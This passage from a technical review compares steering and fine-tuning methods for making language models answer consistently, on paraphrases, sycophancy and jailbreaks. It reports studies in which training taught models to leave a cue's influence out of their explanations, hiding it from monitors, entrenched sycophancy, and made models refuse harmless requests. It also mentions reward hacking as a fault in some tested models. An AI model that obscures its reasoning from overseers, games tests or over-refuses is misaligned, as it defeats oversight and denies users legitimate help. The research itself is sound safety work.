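| RobustSST2 | 85.66 (4.88) | 89.90 (4.54) | 91.39 (1.94) | 74% |
| PopQA sport | 50.83 (0.79) | 53.20 (0.80) | 74.03 (0.95) | 10% |
| PopQA capital | 73.33 (0.73) | 74.36 (0.77) | 70.89 (0.91) | SFT lost accuracy |

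SCS came close to SFT only on RobustSST2, where the original model left little room for improvement. LF-Steering did better, achieving 56% of SFT's gain on RobustBOOLQ and 59% on PopQA sport, but only 9% on RobustMRPC. No steering method clearly beat always answering "equivalent" on RobustMRPC, but the fine-tuned model got 327 of 408 right, so its answers must have depended on the sentences it was given.

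The comparison favours SFT in one respect, because SFT uses the correct answers and so also teaches the task, while SCS uses only whether two answers agree. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on its own most common answer across wordings. Without that test, it is unclear how much of SFT's advantage comes from training and how much from the correct answers.

On PopQA capital, SFT made the answers much more similar but gave about 110 fewer correct answers out of 4,515, while SCS gave about 47 more. Some of the rise in similarity may come from a change in format. If the fine-tuned model gives a bare city name instead of a sentence, two answers that name the same city become identical texts, and the similarity score rises even if the answers agree no more often than before.

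Yang and colleagues also applied SCS to the fine-tuned model. On RobustSST2, accuracy rose from 91.39% to 91.51%, or one more correct answer out of 872. On RobustBOOLQ, accuracy stayed at 81.80% while the standard deviation fell from 3.87 to 3.63. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, though Yang and colleagues describe them as a further enhancement.

### How much computing time steering saves

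SCS took 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours per dataset and SFT took 1.68 to 2.80, so SCS was 12 to 23 times faster. But this saves less than three GPU hours per dataset, and an operator only has to do the training once. For a model that many people will use, that is a weak reason to accept a third or less of SFT's improvement. The saving matters more to someone who wants to try hundreds of different adjustments.

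LF-Steering probably loses this advantage altogether, because it needs a sparse autoencoder. Yang and colleagues don't report how long theirs took to train, but at one second per step, the 32,000 steps on eight GPUs would take about 71 GPU hours. To match even the slowest SFT run, each step would have to take less than 0.04 seconds, which is unlikely when a 7-billion-parameter model has to process a text on every GPU. One autoencoder can serve several tasks, but only if they all use the same layer. For models with published autoencoders, such as the Gemma family, somebody else has already done this training.

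### Training MedGemma-4B on pairs of wordings

Sadanandan and Behzadan first applied LoRA to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B, training on 500 pairs of yes/no questions about X-rays from the Boston hospital. The added matrices amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, and the part that processes images stayed unchanged.

Let p be the model's probabilities for yes and no on the original question, p′ its probabilities on the paraphrase, and y the correct answer. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

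L = L_consistency + λ L_accuracy

L_consistency = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)]

L_accuracy = −log p(y) − log p′(y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The researchers set λ to 1, which weights the two parts equally.

When trained with the consistency term alone, the model began answering yes to every question within the first pass through the data, and its accuracy fell to chance. The table uses an invented question, whose correct answer is no, to show why the loss allows this.

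| Probability of yes, original | Probability of yes, paraphrase | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The consistency term is zero in both of the last two rows, so it doesn't favour the right answer over the wrong one. The model can easily bring this term to zero on every question by always saying yes. The accuracy term penalises that strategy whenever the correct answer is no, but it requires labelled data.

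With both terms, flips on 158 test questions fell from 23 to 7 (14.6% to 4.4%), and the average margin difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130 (84.2% to 82.3%). The researchers call accuracy stable because this drop is not statistically significant, but a test with 158 questions could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

The improvement partly carried over to X-rays from the Spanish hospital. On 250 PadChest questions, half with the answer yes, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. (Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number, so these figures may be averages over two wordings or two runs.)

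### Why LoRA and clamping can't be ranked

LoRA cut flips by 70%, and clamping Feature 3818 in the same model cut them by 31%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that training worked more than twice as well.

The clamping test used 4,407 questions and counted a flip if any paraphrase changed the written answer. The LoRA test used 158 questions, balanced between yes and no, and the answer was taken from the sign of the margin. The unmodified model's accuracy was 78.2% on the clamping questions and 84.2% on the LoRA questions, so the two sets also differed in difficulty.

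The LoRA figure is imprecise too. If the results before and after training are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 31% to 87%, so even on these figures the clamp and the adapter could be equally effective. Running the clamp on the 158 questions, or the adapter on the 4,407, would settle which works better with little extra work.

### Adapters for five layers and for all of them

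In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare two LoRA adapters for MedGemma-4B, one on layers 15 to 19 and one on all 34 layers. Their test has a third set of questions, which includes X-rays from Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each table cell gives accuracy, then the flip rate.

| Model | Boston | Spain | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3%, 6.7% | 59.0%, 13.1% | 57.2%, 12.7% |
| LoRA on layers 15 to 19 | 89.9%, 4.2% | 82.1%, 7.5% | 74.7%, 8.5% |
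| LoRA on all layers | 84.3%, 3.3% | 40.0%, 10.3% | 53.5%, 5.8% |

The adapter on all layers had the lowest flip rate in Boston and Hanoi, but its accuracy on the Spanish X-rays was only 40.0%. The researchers suggest that the adapter memorised patterns in the text of the questions.

A change in how often the models say yes could explain much of the accuracy column. In the follow-up study, about 81% of the correct answers to a set of PadChest questions were yes. If the same holds here, a model that always said yes would score about 81%, close to the five-layer adapter's 82.1%, and one that always said no would score about 19%. The small adapter may therefore have moved towards yes and the large one towards no. This would also explain why accuracy on the balanced PadChest set rose by only 3 points, compared with 23 here. Measuring accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes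 and those whose correct answer is no would show whether the five-layer adapter reads the X-rays better.

This doubt applies less to the large adapter. A model that scores 40.0% can't be saying yes to nearly everything or no to nearly everything, so its lower flip rate isn't simply the result of giving a constant answer. But the model clearly became less accurate as it became more consistent.

### Training on outputs and training on activations

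The consistency loss for MedGemma treats both wordings of a question equally. Irpan and colleagues instead used the clean prompt as the standard and trained models to treat the wrapped prompt, which contains a misleading cue, as they treat the clean one. They compared two methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that same reply, y, after the wrapped prompt:

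L_BCT = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the reply. If the model answered "A" to the clean question but gives "A" a probability of 0.2 when the user suggests B, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces this to 0.11.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains on activations:

L_ACT = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖² over layers and token positions

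Here h(clean) comes from the original model and stays fixed, so training can only move the wrapped prompt's activations towards the clean ones. If the two prompts' activations at some position are (3, 1) and (1, 2), that position contributes 2² + (−1)² = 5. ACT uses only the two prompts, never a reply.

The researchers had meant to match the activations at every position, but this made the model behave erratically. They settled for matching them over the longest stretch of text that the two prompts share at the end. If the cue comes before the question, the loss covers the question but not the cue.

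### Sycophancy

Both methods trained models on questions to which the user had added a wrong answer. The test measured how often a model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The second figure in each cell is accuracy on questions without a suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.0% | 64.0%, 58.6% | 61.7%, 61.6% |
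| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 76.9% | 82.4%, 77.7% | 80.0%, 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 65.9% | 73.3%, 66.5% | 74.0%, 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 81.4% | 80.1%, 83.3% | 79.5%, 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 90.3% | 86.7%, 87.8% | 89.2%, 89.1% |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT gained less than a point, within the margin of error, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. BCT gained 3.2 points on Gemini and lost 1.2 points of accuracy.

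The target replies need to come from the model itself. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

ACT was designed as a trained version of activation patching, but it was much less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced only about two fifths of the improvement from patching every layer (64.0% avoidance against 86%). One likely reason is that ACT does not constrain the activations of the cue itself, which patching overwrote, so a model trained with ACT can still attend to the cue when it writes its reply. ACT's loss also only pulls the activations closer together, whereas patching makes them identical.

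When ACT updated only the second half of this model's layers, avoidance fell from 64.0% to 60.0%. Sadanandan and Behzadan likewise found that training MedGemma's early layers worked best, although both comparisons may partly reflect the number of parameters trained.

ACT and BCT seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the answers became more consistent. ACT brought the activations together but barely lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore give the same answer to two prompts without processing them similarly, which is a reason for caution about methods that use the distance between activations to measure inconsistency.

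### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues then applied both methods to jailbreaks, using harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was disguised. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are averages over two benchmarks of each kind:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
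| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped nine tenths of the jailbreaks that had worked, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The 191 harmless requests were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The researchers also picked settings that favour safety, and expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. The trade-off was much smaller in Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut successful jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.7% and answers to harmless requests fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%.

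ACT's weaker result may come from the rule about shared text. Many jailbreaks add text after the request, which may leave the two prompts with only a few shared tokens at the end. ACT's effect also varied widely between models. On one benchmark, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% in Gemma 2 27B but only from 76.4% to 56.3% in Gemma 3 27B.

For comparison, capping activations along the Assistant Axis reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks. But it was tested on different models and jailbreaks, and none of the four benchmarks contains harmless requests that look harmful, so a similar rise in refusals could have gone unnoticed.

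Consistency training can also target personas directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attack in which the prompt lists individually harmless biographical facts that together point to someone like Hitler, and the model takes on his character. The training set pairs 200 such prompts, all about one person, with the model's replies without the facts. The test covers 44 personas, 43 of them absent from the training set, so it can show whether the model has learned to resist such prompts in general.

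### Making bad behaviour consistent

BCT and ACT assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, they train it to behave badly on both the clean prompt and the altered one. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for ACT and BCT. Each figure covers 20 runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

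| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT did so in 13 of 20, which could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults, which vary from prompt to prompt, and strengthens stable ones. On this view, sycophancy is stable because agreeing with the user works in any conversation, while reward hacking is brittle because its tricks differ from task to task.

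Africa and Mani say their results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already systematically sycophantic, so even the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This is slightly puzzling, since their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with. But they had made the models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which the user was always right, and such a model might reply with praise and confirmation anyway.

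The risk of increased sycophancy may be smaller for finished chat models. Averaged over training methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions. However, scores for complying with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to an average of 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the consistency objective may not be the cause, but the result is a good reason to repeat safety tests after training.

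Ma and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure also made it far less likely to accept real evidence. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes the same problem. A model trained only on misleading cues has no examples from which to learn that some cues are worth following.

### Hiding the influence of a cue

A model's explanation of its reasoning sometimes mentions that a hint in the prompt affected its answer, which is useful to anyone monitoring the model. BCT may teach the model to leave the hint out of its explanation while still following it, because the training target is the whole reply to the clean prompt, and that reply can't mention a hint that wasn't there.

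Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained both models to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on six kinds. On questions where adding the cue still switched the answer to the wrong option, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT.

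Part of this drop could be an artefact of sampling. The researchers sampled one reply with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance. If training removes the switches that the cue caused, chance switches make up a larger share of the rest, and a model wouldn't be expected to mention a cue that didn't affect its answer. But on new kinds of cue, their own method reduced switching in Llama about as much without a significant drop in mentions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

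That method, rate matching, leaves the wording of the reply free and trains only on how often the model follows the cue. It samples 128 replies to the prompt with the cue and 128 to the prompt without it. If p is the share of replies with the cue that choose the suggested answer, and p_ref the share without the cue, each reply to the first prompt receives the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply chose the suggested answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model chooses that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A reply that follows the cue then gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the second kind more common. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero and the pressure stops. Whether the reply mentions the cue never enters the formula.

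BCT reduced switching more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On the other five kinds, the two methods reduced it equally well in Llama. In GPT-OSS, only rate matching reduced average switching across those five, because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation. However, rate matching made GPT-OSS mention the trained cue less often, so it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

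Rate matching also takes more computing than BCT. It needed only 64 questions, but those required 16,384 sampled replies, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect.

Rate matching can also pull all the rates towards their average, so it could suit paraphrases, where neither wording is the clean one. Imran and colleagues didn't test this. A model that answers yes to everything would also have equal rates, so such training would need a safeguard like MedGemma's accuracy term.

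### Steering and training side by side

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Its own comparison is a set of ratings drawn from published work. It rates steering with average differences as reliable, easy to reverse and light on computing and data, while it rates steering with learned dictionaries such as SAEs as needing a lot of both. The reliability rating is hard to reconcile with Braun and colleagues' finding that average-difference vectors moved about a third of inputs the wrong way.

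In practice, the choice of method often depends on access. Steering and ACT require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. SFT, BCT and rate matching can work through a service that lets customers fine-tune a model without seeing its activations. A trained model also runs at its normal speed, while steering adds work to every reply, from about 2% for clamping one feature in MedGemma-4B to 85% for gated steering in MedGemma-1.5-4B.

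Steering is easier to undo than fine-tuning, since an operator can switch it off for a single request. Removing a LoRA adapter is nearly as simple. After other fine-tuning, the operator has to restore a saved copy of the model.

The effects in the table come from different tests, so they can be compared directly only among SCS, LF-Steering and SFT, and between BCT and ACT.

| Method | Cost | Data | Access needed | How to undo it | Size of effect | Known failures |
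|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours | 500 pairs of prompts, no correct answers | Activations | Switch off | Accuracy up 1.0 to 11.1 points | Accuracy falls if the shift is too strong |
| LF-Steering | Training an SAE on eight GPUs | 850,000 texts and 500 pairs with correct answers | Activations | Switch off | Accuracy up 1.2 to 20.0 points | Answers to one task became slightly less alike |
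| Clamping Feature 3818 | About 2% more running time, given an SAE | 158 flips to find the feature | Activations | Switch off | Flips down from 15.6% to 10.8% | Accuracy down 1.3 points, most flips remain |
| SFT | 1.68 to 2.80 GPU hours | 500 examples with correct answers | Fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | Accuracy from 2.4 points down to 35.4 points up | Less accurate on capital cities |
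| LoRA with an accuracy term | 4.4 million trained parameters | 500 pairs with correct answers | Weights | Remove the adapter | Flips down from 14.6% to 4.4% | Always answers yes without the accuracy term |
| BCT | Fine-tuning on the model's own replies | Pairs of clean and wrapped prompts | Fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | Jailbreak success down from 57.5% to 5.7% | Refuses harmless requests, can hide a cue's influence |
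| ACT | Fine-tuning on prompts only | Pairs of clean and wrapped prompts | Weights and activations | Restore the old weights | Jailbreak success down from 57.5% to 38.1% | Made already sycophantic models worse |
| Rate matching | 256 replies per question | 64 questions with and without a cue | Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | Remove the adapter | As good as BCT or better on new kinds of cue | One model mentioned the trained cue less often |
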